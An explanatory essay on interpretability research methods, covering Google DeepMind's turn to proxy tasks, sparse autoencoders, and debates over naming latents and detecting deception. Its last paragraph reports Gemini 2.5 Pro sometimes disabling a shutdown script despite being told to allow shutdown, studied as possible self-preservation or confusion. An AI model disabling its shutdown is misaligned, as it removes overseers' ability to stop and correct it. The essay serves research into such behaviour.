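Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging an explanation mainly by how useful it is. The company's interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now measures its work on proxy tasks, which are concrete problems in current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. One such task is to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and tracked how accurately they reconstructed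 activations, but this taught it little about what the latents were good for. It learned more from testing whether classifiers built from a few latents worked better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected that they would, but by and large they did not.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, came to think that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond toy models and that such explanations were out of reach. He now recommends judging work on model internals by how well it does on practical tasks.

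Success on a task can show that a direction is useful without showing that its name is right. For example, Marks and colleagues improved their classifier of professors and nurses by removing certain latents, but the improvement didn't show that those latents were correctly named. In Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the conclusion about evaluation awareness depended on the name being right. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty and warns that proxies can also mislead. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

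Both views leave room for free exploration and expect it to end in a prediction that could turn out to be false. Google DeepMind accepts such a prediction as the proxy task for a project that aims to understand something. It also holds that rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and from using evidence from several sources, and no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. The two views differ mainly over how much testing a name needs when no practical decision depends on it.

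The team followed the exclusion procedure in one of its own investigations without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". This could have been self-preservation, or confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion, so the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then complied every time. A strong drive for self-preservation should have produced at least some resistance, so the result favours confusion. However, a weak preference for staying on that gives way to a clear order would also fit, and the researchers would need another experiment to distinguish it from confusion.
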